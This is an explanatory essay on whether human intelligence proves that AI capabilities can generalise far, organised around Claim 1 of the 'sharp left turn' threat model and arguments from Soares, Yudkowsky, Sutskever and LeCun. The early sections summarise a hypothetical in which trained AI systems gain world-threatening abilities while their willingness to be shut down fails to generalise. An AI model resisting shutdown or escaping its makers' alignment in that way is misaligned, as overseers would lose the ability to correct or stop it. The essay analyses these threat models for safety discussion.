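# Whether humans prove that general intelligence generalises far, and what counts as a new domain

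## The exchange that raised the question, and the terms it turns on

Generalisation is the ability to do well in situations that differ from those a learner has already met. A well-known argument about the risks of advanced AI relies on the premise that a sufficiently capable AI system will be good at things nobody trained it to do. A common defence of this premise is that human beings already generalise this way, so such a mind is possible. In this defence, humanity serves as an existence proof, an actual case showing that something is possible, though not that it is likely or easy to produce. Others deny that human beings generalise this way, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as a new thing to be good at.

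*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Vika, Varma and colleagues, 2022) splits a loosely stated worry about AI into separate claims that people can accept or reject one at a time. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind who posts as Vika, wrote it with Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong. They published it in August 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The dispute appears in compact form in the comments, where readers argued over whether humans already satisfy the first claim.

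### The sharp left turn and Claim 1

The worry comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he guessed that some team will eventually get an AI system that generalises so well, and so far outside its training, that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology and threatens the whole world. He expects the methods that had kept the system aligned (pointed at the goals its makers intended) to stop working at the same time. This combination is called the sharp left turn. As an example, he imagines a laboratory that trains its systems in many video games, where they learn to follow objectives stated in English and to let certain characters remove them from play. The staff conclude that alignment is easy, but then the systems' abilities spread far beyond the games and their willingness to be shut down does not.

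Soares took the pattern from human evolution, so the human case was part of the idea well before anyone offered it as a proof. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and hunger and sexual desire served that end well enough. When the apes' descendants became able to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and mate for the sake of their genes. Soares added that he meant whatever humans have and chimpanzees lack, not recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system redesigns itself to become more intelligent.

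Descriptions of the sharp left turn differ on how fast it has to be. In the blog version of the 2022 post, partly preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Refining the Sharp Left Turn Threat Model*, Krakovna defines it as a possible rapid increase in capabilities that could stop alignment methods from working. The Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* page doesn't mention speed and describes only capabilities that generalise across many domains while alignment does not. The difference matters a little here, because people who cite humans as proof usually have in mind how many things humans can do, not how suddenly they became able to do them.

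Vika and colleagues distinguished between the two. Their Claim 1 is that capabilities will generalise far, meaning to many domains. Claim 2 is that alignment techniques that worked before will fail during the transition. Claim 3 is that humans will be unable to intervene, because they either don't notice in time or notice but make too little progress. Simultaneous improvement across domains and a sudden jump are optional additions to Claim 1 that would make the situation worse if true.

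Claim 1 is that there is an AI system that performs well and generalises. A system performs well if it can accomplish impressive feats or score highly on measures that people care about. The post defines generalising as performing well in new domains, ones "not optimized for during training", with "no domain-specific tuning". A domain is a family of tasks that share inputs, rules and goals, such as chess, tax law or surgery. There is no agreed way to draw the borders between domains, and much of the argument about humans is about those borders.

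The definition has more than one condition, and they are easy to confuse. "Not optimized for" is weaker than "never encountered". For example, a child who grows up in a restaurant kitchen but is never taught to cook has encountered cooking many times without being trained for it. "No domain-specific tuning" is a further condition, which requires that the system get no extra training in the new domain between the end of its main training and the test.

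The argument needs all this because no developer is going to train an AI system directly to disempower humanity. If a system is good at that task anyway, the skill must have come from training on other things. A system whose abilities stayed within its training domains could still do damage, but not by this route. One of the four authors later compared the sharp left turn with a milder threat model that more researchers accept, and found that the milder model leaves out the sudden jump and includes at most a weaker form of Claim 2, but still includes Claim 1. Claim 1 therefore matters even to people who reject the sharp left turn.

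### Three comments

The first commenter quoted Claim 1 and asked whether humans weren't already an existence proof of it, adding that the point about a "core" of general intelligence then seemed unnecessary. The core is a supposed simple structure of thought that explains competence in many domains at once, and Vika and colleagues had listed it as the argument for Claim 1. The objection is understandable, because if the question is whether something can exist, one example settles it without a theory of how the example works.

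An example proves Claim 1 only if it passes the claim's test, which is good performance in a new domain without tuning. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay from the same circle of forums, argues that general intelligence exists by definition, because the term refers to human intelligence and humans exist. That doesn't show that humans pass the test, whatever we call their intelligence. The essay's next question is in what sense humans are "general". The label also matters little to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who write on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that their argument does not depend on whether ChatGPT is "really" a general intelligence, since what matters is what such systems do.

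The person who replied to the first comment accepted its factual premise and agreed that if humans satisfy the conditions of Claim 1, this is evidence that machines that do the same can be built, but had two reservations. The first was that in the threat model, the core is supposed to explain both why humans can satisfy those conditions and why the first artificial general intelligence might do so too. The second was that Claim 1 should state more clearly that such a design is likely to be found and built, since possibility is not enough.

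This answer is better than it may look, because it makes the core relevant again. A human brain might be one workable design among billions that do not work, in which case its existence would tell engineers very little about what they are going to stumble on. But if humans owe their range to a simple structure that many kinds of training lead towards, the human case is evidence about what training will produce. *Sharp Left Turn discourse*, a later review of the debate, draws that inference and predicts that a future advance will open up every domain to AI, because this is what happened in humans. Quintin Pope's essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* rejects the inference from evolution outright.

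The third commenter disputed the premise that the other two shared. This commenter wrote that humans do not satisfy the definition, or at least not until someone makes it more specific, because the answer depends on what "new domains" and "perform well" mean. As examples, the commenter said that people who have learned to crawl on hardwood floors can crawl on carpet, but people who have learned to hunt fly larvae will need further training before they can hunt big game.

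The examples are good ones, partly because they are so different. Carpet has a different grip and texture, but the body, the movements and the aim are the same, and most people would hesitate to call it a new domain. Between hunting larvae and hunting big game, nearly everything changes except the name. Big game flees or attacks, the weapons are different, and the hunter has to track, wait and often work with others. The examples leave anyone defending the existence proof with an awkward choice. If small changes are enough to make a new domain, humans generalise to new domains all the time, but so do cats when they walk from a kitchen floor onto grass. If a new domain requires large changes, humans seem to need training for each one.

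I think most readers would object that this last step is hasty, since "will need further training" could mean a fortnight or a decade. But that objection defends a different claim, that humans learn fast, and the post's definition doesn't mention speed of learning.

The first and third commenters also quoted the post differently. In the first comment, Claim 1 concerns a system that "generalizes far outside of its training distribution", which is close to the phrase Soares had used in his original post. The third commenter quoted the post's current definition, which refers to new domains and rules out tuning. Perhaps the authors revised the post between the two comments.

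The two wordings can lead to opposite conclusions about the same person, such as a rocket engineer. If the training distribution is our ancestors' life on the savannah, rocket engineering lies very far outside it. The engineer is then a fine example of far generalisation, and the appeal to humans is strong under the wording the first commenter quoted. But the engineer also spent years at university learning about propulsion, which looks very much like domain-specific tuning, so the appeal is doubtful under the wording the third commenter quoted.

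### Distributions, transfer and priors

The vocabulary in this dispute comes largely from machine learning and psychology. Suppose a woman learns to drive in a flat, dry town. Her training distribution is the range of situations she learned from, together with how often each occurred: thousands of quiet junctions, a fair amount of heavy traffic, rain on one day in thirty, and no snow. The frequencies matter because she may handle rain badly even though it lies inside her range, having met so little of it.

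Out-of-distribution generalisation means performing well in situations unlike those in the training distribution. A driver does this if she drives well on a snowbound mountain road the first winter she sees one. The term covers everything from a slightly unusual junction to a different planet, so calling a situation "out of distribution" conveys little without saying how far out it is and in which respect.

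Transfer is the effect of learning one task on performance in another. It is near when the tasks are alike, as with driving a car and driving a van, and far when they differ, as with driving a car and sailing a boat. Far transfer may even hurt performance, as when someone used to a steering wheel pushes the tiller the way she wants to go and the boat turns the other way. Good performance in a new domain does not by itself show transfer. If the driver sails well because she is strong, calm and good at judging wind, driving may have contributed nothing.

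Robotics researchers face the same distinction between near and far. OODA Loop's *AI models let robots carry out tasks in unfamiliar environments* describes a project by researchers from New York University, Meta and the company Hello Robot. One of them, Mahi Shafiullah, contrasted the usual goal of getting robots to do everything with the neglected goal of getting them to do what they already know how to do, everywhere. A robot that can open any door in any house is like the crawler on carpet, but that doesn't mean it can cook. Epoch AI also tested for the second goal when it assessed autonomous robots at industrial, household and navigation tasks, judging each robot on transfer to new environments and new objects.

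A prior is what a learner brings to a task before any experience of it. Our driver came to her first lesson already able to judge distance and feel acceleration, and she firmly expected solid objects not to pass through one another. Some of this came from evolution and the rest from childhood. According to an article in Scientific American, general-purpose robots are scarce because they lack a prior of the second kind, the physical intuition that people acquire through experience and engineers still cannot give to machines.

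Priors make the human evidence hard to interpret. When a person does something well at the first attempt, one observer sees generalisation to a new task, and another sees a task for which evolution or upbringing had already prepared the person. Both can be right about what happened but disagree about how much of the preparation to count, and therefore about how new the task was.

### Doing well at once and learning quickly

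"Perform well" is also ambiguous, and this ambiguity is probably the more important of the two. It can refer to either immediate performance or learning efficiency. Immediate performance is doing a new task well on the first attempt, without practice or instruction. Learning efficiency is how little practice or data a learner needs to become good at the task.

If p(n) is a learner's score on a new task after n hours of practice, then p(0) is immediate performance, and a learner is efficient when p(n) reaches some chosen standard while n is still small. A learner can do well on one measure and badly on the other. One learner might score 40 out of 100 at the first attempt and 45 after a hundred hours, while another starts at 2 and reaches 80 in the same time. The second is far more efficient despite its lower first score, so whether it "generalises better" depends on when the two are tested.

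People are often like the second learner. An adult who has never studied Finnish understands almost nothing of it on the first day, but can hold a conversation in it after a couple of years of steady work. Taken literally, "no domain-specific tuning" refers to performance on the first day, when humans do poorly at Finnish and at big-game hunting. Anyone who finds it obvious that humans are general is probably thinking of what humans can do after practice.

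Vika and colleagues may not have intended the literal reading. They also listed ways capabilities might come to generalise far, and most of these involve a system that keeps learning or reasoning outside the process that trained it, much as human culture develops outside genetic evolution and faster. The system might write documents to itself, or accumulate knowledge in a memory until that knowledge reaches some critical point. Or training might produce a general method of learning that replaces a collection of domain-specific tricks. Such a system could be quite bad at a new domain at first and become good at it later, without its developers training it further in that domain.

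The answer then depends on what "tuning" covers. If it means only what developers do to a system, a woman who takes up big-game hunting at thirty and learns it from her neighbours has had no tuning, and the third commenter's example is not a counterexample. If it means any instruction or practice in the domain, she has had a great deal. The third commenter evidently meant the broad sense, since both examples start from people who were taught something. Soares used the narrow sense. In his post, the training that humans did without on the way to the moon was many generations of killing off the least successful rocket engineers. He did not count the engineers' years of study. A commenter on the post asked him whether raising a child would count as a real example of intelligence being developed.

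## The case that humans generalise far

If years of study do not count as tuning, people can cite a lot of evidence that human intelligence is general. They usually start by comparing humans with other animals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the example of bees and beavers, which build hives and dams by instinct. A human can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam reinforced with a honeycomb structure. Humans also worked out special relativity and learned to build skyscrapers, although nobody is born knowing how to do either. The bee and beaver example also appears in an earlier chapter for a Cambridge handbook, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

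Put as strongly as possible, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People succeed in domains that were absent from the environment in which their ancestors evolved.
2. They have no instincts for those domains.
3. Much the same cognitive machinery serves them in all of those domains.
4. So a learner with such reach is physically possible.

Logically, the conclusion follows from human success alone, since whatever people do must be possible. The premises about instincts and machinery are there to show that humans are a good guide to what a single learning system can do. They would be a poor guide if they had a separate instinct for each domain, or many unrelated mechanisms that an engineer would have to copy one at a time.

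### Success without instinct

A peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale dives miles below the surface, and each would die in the other's environment. Humans have gone faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale in vehicles they designed, as Soares and Yudkowsky write in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a supplement to their book.

However, building a submarine takes thousands of people and techniques accumulated over a long time, so "people succeed" is more clearly true of humanity than of any one person, and the conclusion is about a single learner. Reading, calculus and flying a light aircraft are safer examples, because one person can master all three and none of them existed on the savannah.

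*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* perhaps states the premise about instincts most bluntly. It describes general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics) even though they evolved under "literally zero selection pressure" to do so. That seems right, but evolution could still have helped indirectly. Yudkowsky says that programmers have to use parts of the brain that evolved for other purposes, such as the visual cortex, and he thinks this is one reason humans program so badly. He also concedes that people find it easier to learn to walk than to learn calculus, though calculus is objectively simpler. The premise is therefore true only in the sense that people have no dedicated instinct for astrophysics, since they still start with abilities that evolved for other purposes.

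### Sutskever on mathematics and code

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, has an argument that takes this inherited help into account. He gave it in a November 2025 interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*. He started from the claim that AI models generalise much worse than people do. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel expected the second to have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He thinks the models are like the first student, but with even more practice.

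Evolution is an obvious explanation for the human advantage, and Sutskever largely accepts it for vision, hearing and movement. All our ancestors needed to move well, so people may have an extremely good prior for movement. He treats driving the same way. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has pointed out that people learn to drive after about ten hours of practice, but they start with excellent eyesight. Sutskever believes that at five, when he was excited about cars, he could already recognise them well enough to drive. A five-year-old spends most of his time at home and sees little variety, so evolution may explain much of this ability too. Fast learning in such areas is therefore weak evidence that people are good at learning in general.

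Mathematics and programming, by contrast, are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Sutskever reasons that if people still learn them well and do them reliably, a complicated prior is probably not the explanation. People may instead have "just better machine learning, period". He first mentioned language as well, but sensibly relied mainly on mathematics and coding, since people have been talking for far longer than they have been writing code. Patel observed that models were already better than the average person at all three, but the argument is about learning efficiency, and a model can outscore people while needing vastly more data to learn.

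Sutskever thinks there is probably a way to build a machine that learns as people do, and that the existence of people is "a proof that it can be done". His one reservation is that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which could make the job harder.

This argument is better than a list of human achievements because it sets aside those that an evolved prior could explain. Its weak point is the claim that people are reliable in the recent domains. Almost everyone can cross a crowded room without bumping into anybody, while many adults cannot add fractions after years of school. Human skill seems to be greatest where evolution helped most, which suggests that priors account for much of it. Even in programming, people could benefit from priors that evolved for other purposes, such as an inherited knack for planning or following instructions. But millions of people with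 no instinct for code have learned to write it, which is hard to explain without some fairly general ability to learn.

### One set of machinery for many domains

Checking whether the same machinery serves all these domains is harder, because people can't observe how their own brains produce a skill. Yudkowsky asks his readers to imagine an ancient Greek who has never heard of the cerebral cortex. To this Greek, a ship's captain and a smith do completely different work, and learning to fight with a spear does not teach anyone to fight with a sword. Someone who knew a little about the brain might notice that all four activities involve assembling small tactics into larger ones and correcting movements as they happen. If human brains are better than chimpanzee brains at those two tasks, humans will be better at all four activities. Yudkowsky's illustration is deliberately crude, and the real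 list of shared tasks would be much longer.

He expects shared machinery because humans outdo chimpanzees at an enormous number of things. By his figures, the two species share 95 per cent of their DNA and the human brain is only three times as large. If sailing, smithing and mathematics had nothing in common, it would be a strange coincidence for one species to be better at all of them. This is probably the best evidence for the premise, though it doesn't identify the shared ingredient, which could be either a way of reasoning or language and the ability to learn from other people.

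A commenter on *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* mentioned a related argument that evolution has had time for only a few complex adaptations since our line split from the other primates, so whatever makes humans intelligent must be fairly simple. This argument limits how much evolution added to the ape brain. It doesn't show that the ape brain was already simple, and an engineer starting from scratch has to supply what that brain provided too.

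Brain size is one candidate for what evolution added. According to Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*, the human cortex would cover four sheets of typing paper if flattened, and a chimpanzee's only one. The article suggests that size alone is an incomplete explanation, and that a specialised facility may serve language, the planning of hand movements, music and dance. Those abilities would then share machinery, but it would be a specialisation with unusually many uses rather than a general method of thought.

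The brain can have specialised regions even if it has only one basic way of learning. *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* explains that brain damage can destroy very specific abilities, and that patients with damage in the same place tend to lose the same ones. This is good evidence that different regions do different jobs. But the regions might still all work in the same way, because the cortex could be running many copies of one learning procedure on different inputs. Damage to the copy that receives signals from the eyes would then affect sight and leave speech alone.

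### The core of general intelligence

Yudkowsky makes a bolder claim in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Point 22 is that a "relatively simple core structure" explains why complicated cognitive machines work. He says this is why general intelligence exists at all, and not just many unrelated special-purpose solutions. He argues that humans can walk on the Moon because this core suits any environment with a great deal of structure and regularity, which includes the Moon as well as the savannah.

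Point 21 describes how a learner might acquire such a core. A false belief makes a creature's predictions fail. If its way of forming beliefs is faulty, its predictions keep failing, and the process that shaped it will tend to correct the fault. That process might be natural selection or gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network slightly in response to its errors. Yudkowsky thinks there is more or less one right way to find out what the world is like, and that both processes push learners towards it.

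Later in the list he compares the core to arithmetic, imagining a system that trains on so many sums that its machinery comes to reflect what all arithmetic has in common. The comparison is appealing because the rule for carrying digits takes only a few lines to write down and works for numbers of any length, whereas a table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries and is no use for adding 222 and 222.

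If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies gives a more everyday example of two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises her routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and the office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on the routes she knows, but Beth can drive to places she has never visited, avoid the rush hour, or even help design another town's streets.

These comparisons show that some ways of learning transfer to new cases much better than others, but not that one structure lies behind competence in surgery, chess and courtship. A map of a town is still only about towns, and nobody has produced the equivalent of the carrying rule for thought in general. The core of general intelligence is a hypothesis for now. The MIRI list describes it as "the capability that generalizes far out of its original distribution", which covers what the core does but not how. Soares and Yudkowsky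 admit that there is no mature formal theory of generality, and that they cannot measure environments and challenges well enough to construct one.

### Why people who do well on one test do well on others

Some readers will think that psychologists found the core long ago. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on other kinds too. Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, found a correlation of 0.67 between students' scores in French and in English. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one score that the other predicts, about 45 per cent in this case. From the scores on all the tests, he calculated a single central factor, now known as *g*, which had a correlation of 0.88 with the French score and so predicted about 77 per cent of its variation.

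The simplest model treats each score as a mixture of *g* and something specific to the subject. The correlation between two subjects is then the product of their correlations with *g*, so subjects that correlate with *g* at 0.9 and 0.8 would correlate with each other at 0.72.

These correlations between test scores don't show transfer, because they compare different people, whereas transfer is a change in one person. For example, adults with strong arms usually have strong legs, but a month of press-ups does very little for anyone's legs. Similarly, students who are good at French may be good at English because they are healthy or had good teachers, and another term of French might add nothing to their English.

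The correlations don't require a general ability, as the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916. Suppose the mind consists of 100 small, independent abilities of equal importance, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Any two tests will share 36 abilities on average, so their scores will have a correlation of about 36/60, or 0.6. With enough tests, no single ability will be used in all of them.

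Yudkowsky counts *g* as some evidence for general intelligence, because *g* probably wouldn't exist without it. But he doesn't rest his case on *g* either, because it describes differences among humans, and he wants to explain the difference between humans and chimpanzees. He says someone trying to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay up at all, not why some pigeons fly faster than others. If everyone on Earth were an identical twin with an identical upbringing, there would be almost no variation from which to calculate *g*, but people could still learn everything they learn now.

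### Generality as a threshold

Thane Ruthenis, in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. He compares it to Turing-completeness, the ability of a set of rules to carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Some very simple systems have this ability, but a system that falls just short of Turing-completeness does not. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar comparison in reply to LeCun.

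Ruthenis thinks human intelligence has this kind of universality. He says people can imagine any mathematical object and can also treat many objects as one, as when they see a series of chess moves as a strategy or a mass of traders as a market. The whole follows different rules from its parts, and people learn those rules too. If mathematics can describe everything in the world, then people can understand anything in it. Some systems are too complicated to hold in the head, but pen and paper help, and Ruthenis thinks the remaining limits are only quantitative.

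In the comments, Ruthenis added that a general intelligence must also be able to plan with whatever new model it has built. He imagined that you lose all memory of tic-tac-toe, are told the rules, and have an hour to think before playing against a machine that moves at random. He expects you to win easily, because you can work out from the rules alone that the centre square is a good one. This is one of the few arguments on this side about immediate performance, but the game is tiny and a random opponent is easy to beat. You would also still remember a great deal about lines, turns and other games.

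The commenter cfoster0 agreed that Turing-completeness is a threshold but replied that computers crossed it decades ago. Crossing it does not make useful programs easy to find. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 possible 100-bit programs, and a machine that tested a billion every second would need some forty trillion years to get through them all. Useful programs are usually far longer. In practice, people find good ones by trial and error and careful engineering, often starting from somebody else's work. In cfoster0's view, humans differ from other animals mainly because language and culture have let humans accumulate better mental content, and both may well run much the same learning algorithms.

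Ruthenis answered that if true generality didn't exist, we would expect to see octopuses doing things that benefit them for reasons no human could understand. We don't see this, and he takes that as a sign that humans can model anything. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a pattern no human could grasp would probably look like noise to us, and we wouldn't know we had missed it.

cfoster0 seems to be right on the main point. An old laptop is also Turing-complete, so Turing-completeness can't explain why a physicist is more capable. Ruthenis can reply that the laptop lacks the planning method, but he hasn't shown that the planning method is all-or-nothing. He also allows that a mind may have to grow into its generality, as humans did when they kept hunting and gathering for thousands of years after their brains reached modern size. Another commenter on the essay accepted the threshold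 but thought humans are only just over it, since a person needs years of education to become an aeronautical engineer.

A further comment suggests how a gradual change could look like a threshold. In the series a + ar + ar² + …, each term is r times the one before. The sum is 2a when r is 0.5, 5a when r is 0.8, 10a when r is 0.9, and infinite when r reaches 1. If r stands for how much each insight helps to find the next, a steady increase in r would bring modest returns for a long time and then enormous ones.

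The existence proof does not need a threshold for generality. Soares and Yudkowsky say that generality comes in degrees. IBM's Deep Blue could play chess but not checkers. The algorithms behind AlphaGo, which Google DeepMind built for the board game Go, also did very well at chess and Atari video games. They could not fetch milk from the store, but they were more general than Deep Blue.

### What kind of learner is possible

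An engineer would also want to know how complicated a learner with human reach has to be. Michael Nielsen's *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence*, on LibreTexts, separates the question of whether an intelligent computer is possible from whether a simple set of principles can explain intelligence. Nielsen doesn't seriously doubt that such a computer is possible, though it may be extremely complicated. The human case answers the first question, while Yudkowsky's point 22 answers the second by claiming that intelligence has a relatively simple core. Somebody could accept humans as an existence proof and still reject that claim.

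A general learner can learn a wide range of tasks found in our world, but it is not universal, because it cannot learn every task that a computer could do. Humans, for example, cannot beat the best chess programs or reverse a secure hash, a code designed so that nobody can recover the original text. Yudkowsky also warns against assuming that a general intelligence must be as capable as a human overall. Humans have specialised innate abilities for running, throwing stones and outwitting one another, and a mind without them might be weaker than ours but still highly general.

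Sutskever told Patel that "a human being is not an AGI", meaning an artificial general intelligence that can already do everything. People have a foundation of skills, he said, but they lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning throughout their working lives. He described the superintelligence he would like to build as an exceptionally gifted 15-year-old who knows very little and is eager to become a programmer or a doctor. Soares and Yudkowsky likewise advise judging generality by how much a thing learns rather than how much it knows.

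By this standard, a hunter of fly larvae who needs training before he can hunt big game still counts as general if he learns reasonably fast. Claim 1, read literally, sets a higher standard. Sutskever's 15-year-old would not meet it, because they would be a terrible doctor on the first day.

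## The case that human intelligence is specialised

Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues, including Yann LeCun (2026), also judge intelligence by how quickly a system learns, but they reach the opposite conclusion about people. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argue that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. They regard people as specialists who adapt very well to the sorts of task that mattered for survival and poorly to the rest. If this is right, humans prove that a very capable specialist is possible, but not that a general learner is.

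### A standard drawn from human tasks

People who call humans general may mean that an ordinary educated adult can do many things, such as planning, using tools and thinking abstractly, or that humanity can train somebody for any task, such as medicine, plumbing or chess. Goldfeder and colleagues think both claims are circular, because humans define generality by what humans do and then find that humans have it. A list of tasks based on what bats do would include catching insects in the dark by echo, which humans can't do.

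The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly complains that most descriptions of artificial general intelligence are either circular or mystical. The circular ones, such as "smarter than humans in every way", leave "smarter" undefined, and the mystical ones describe a power to solve any problem.

The charge of circularity is fair against anyone who says that general intelligence exists by definition because humans have it. It is weaker against the comparison with other animals. For any species, we can ask how many tasks its members learn that played no part in their ancestors' lives. This test isn't defined by reference to humans, and a bat's echolocation doesn't count, since bats evolved to echolocate. Humans still learn far more such tasks than other animals do.

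Goldfeder and colleagues are more sympathetic to the idea that humanity can train somebody for any task, because they also value the ability to adapt. But they object to the word "any", because they think people adapt well only "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". They don't give an independent way to tell which tasks fall within this range. Nobody evolved to do plumbing, let alone the mathematics and coding that Sutskever bases his case on. If the range includes whatever people learn well, the claim is as circular as the one it replaces.

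### Moravec's paradox

Part of their evidence is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Tasks that people find easy, such as walking, are hard for computers, while some tasks that people find hard, such as chess, are much easier for them. The usual explanation is that natural selection refined the brain's machinery for walking over a very long time, so we now walk without noticing the work involved. We have no such machinery for chess and must work through it consciously. How hard a task feels therefore reflects how well evolution equipped us for it more than how much computation it takes.

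LeCun makes the same point with the example of learning to drive. In a talk described in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*, he said that language models could pass the bar exam, although no car could drive itself everywhere.

Moravec's paradox is good evidence that people misjudge their own abilities. Most of us would admire a chess master more than a waiter carrying a full tray through a crowd, although the waiter's task may need far more computation. But people can learn chess and calculus even though they find them hard, and a cat can't learn them at all. The paradox shows that people are much better in some areas than in others, and it leaves open how good they can become where evolution gave them little help.

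### Whether Magnus Carlsen is good at chess

Goldfeder and colleagues use Magnus Carlsen as an example to argue that people are bad at chess. Many consider him the greatest player of all time, but he is not good compared with the best computers. They add that writing a program that plays much better than Carlsen is no longer particularly difficult, so in their view he is good only by human standards.

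LeCun's explanation is that people lack the speed and memory to search through possible moves. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, two for each side, means considering roughly 810,000 sequences (30^4). Looking six ahead means considering 729 million. A computer can examine a great many of these, while a person examines very few and relies on a trained sense of which moves deserve attention.

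This seems right about chess, but it changes the meaning of "perform well". Carlsen obviously performs well as Vika and colleagues used the phrase. He fails only if performing well means coming close to the best any machine could do. An AI system could outwit every human and still perform badly by that standard, so the standard is of little use in arguing about whether AI systems might become dangerous.

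The example is also a poor fit for the measure that Goldfeder and colleagues prefer, the speed of learning, because Carlsen's final strength is little evidence of how fast he learned. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, became stronger than any human in a matter of hours, but it played tens of millions of games against itself to do so, more than a person could play in many lifetimes. Carlsen therefore learned faster only if speed is measured in games rather than hours.

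### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also make a mathematical argument against definitions of artificial general intelligence that claim true generality. It relies on the No Free Lunch theorem, a result from the 1990s about learners that see some labelled items and must predict the labels of the rest. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a simple version. If every possible way of labelling the items is equally likely, every learner has the same expected error rate on the items it has not seen. With k possible labels, that rate is (k − 1)/k, which is no better than guessing. It is 50 per cent for yes-or-no questions and 90 per cent for recognising the ten digits.

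Suppose there are three kinds of berry, red, blue and white, and each is either safe (S) or poisonous (P). There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules:

SSS, SSP, SPS, SPP, PSS, PSP, PPS, PPP

Somebody eats the red berry and the blue berry and comes to no harm. Only SSS and SSP are still possible. An optimist predicts that the white berry is safe, which is correct under SSS, and a pessimist predicts that it is poisonous, which is correct under SSP. If the two rules are equally likely, each person has a 50 per cent chance of being right. The same is true after any other pair of results, because for every rule there is another that differs only in the white berry. More experience doesn't help. With 20 kinds of berry there are 1,048,576 rules, and 19 results still leave two, which disagree about the last berry.

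Even a modest tendency for berries in this forest to be alike lets one learner beat another. Suppose SSS and PPP each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six rules have 1/12 each. After two safe berries, SSS is three times as likely as SSP, so the optimist is right 75 per cent of the time and the pessimist 25 per cent. When the first two berries differ, every learner still has a 50 per cent chance of being right. Overall, a learner who expects the third berry to match whenever the first two agree will be right two times in three.

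The argument therefore depends on whether all rules are equally likely. Lattimore and Hutter point out that if they were, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data, can be used to measure how much our world differs from one where all data are equally likely. A million ones in a row have a very short program, while the results of a million coin tosses probably need a program about a million bits long. If all strings of a given length are equally likely, fewer than one in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues found that real datasets, by contrast, compress a great deal (*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, 2023).

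They also tested whether a learner built for one domain could cope with others. They converted tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, into images and gave them to neural networks designed for computer vision. The networks lost much of the advantage of their design, because neighbouring columns in a table needn't be related in the way neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually are. The networks still predicted unseen cases well, and the researchers used the simplicity of the trained networks to prove limits on their error. This shows that preferring simple patterns helps in domains that have little else in common, though it doesn't make a vision network the best tool for predicting airline delays.

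In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint explain a version of the theorem for search problems: all search methods do equally well on average over a finite set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation. If the problems are to find the lowest point in a landscape, then for each landscape in the set, the set must also contain every landscape made by shuffling its heights among the same places. In real valleys, a step downhill usually brings you nearer to the bottom, and shuffling would destroy this pattern. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the sets of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

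### What the theorem rules out

Another version of the theorem makes no assumption about which problems are likely. As Goldblum and colleagues describe it, for every learner there is some task that it will probably do badly but another learner would do perfectly. This version does rule out universal intelligence, if that means success in every possible environment.

The usual definition of universal intelligence asks for a little less. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, score a system by adding up its performance across all computable environments:

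score = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

Here μ is an environment, V(μ) is the system's expected performance in it, and K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity in bits. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a complexity of 20 bits. This weighting follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Because of the weighting, the averaging version of the theorem doesn't apply to the score, and some systems can score higher than others. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI is designed to maximise a score of this kind, but no real computer could run it exactly.

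The weighting is disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to connect intelligence with decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. Lattimore and Hutter call their own proof of an advantage under such a weighting "extremely weak", since it shows only that some learner does better than chance, perhaps by very little.

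They also show that a learner with a sensible preference for simplicity can go wrong. They take the sixteen four-digit strings of 0s and 1s, from 0000 to 1111, and label each with its first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight strings finds that every label is 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. A learner that sees a random selection would probably find the right rule. So even in an orderly world, what a learner can do outside its experience depends on what that experience was. This is a better reason to doubt far generalisation than the theorem is.

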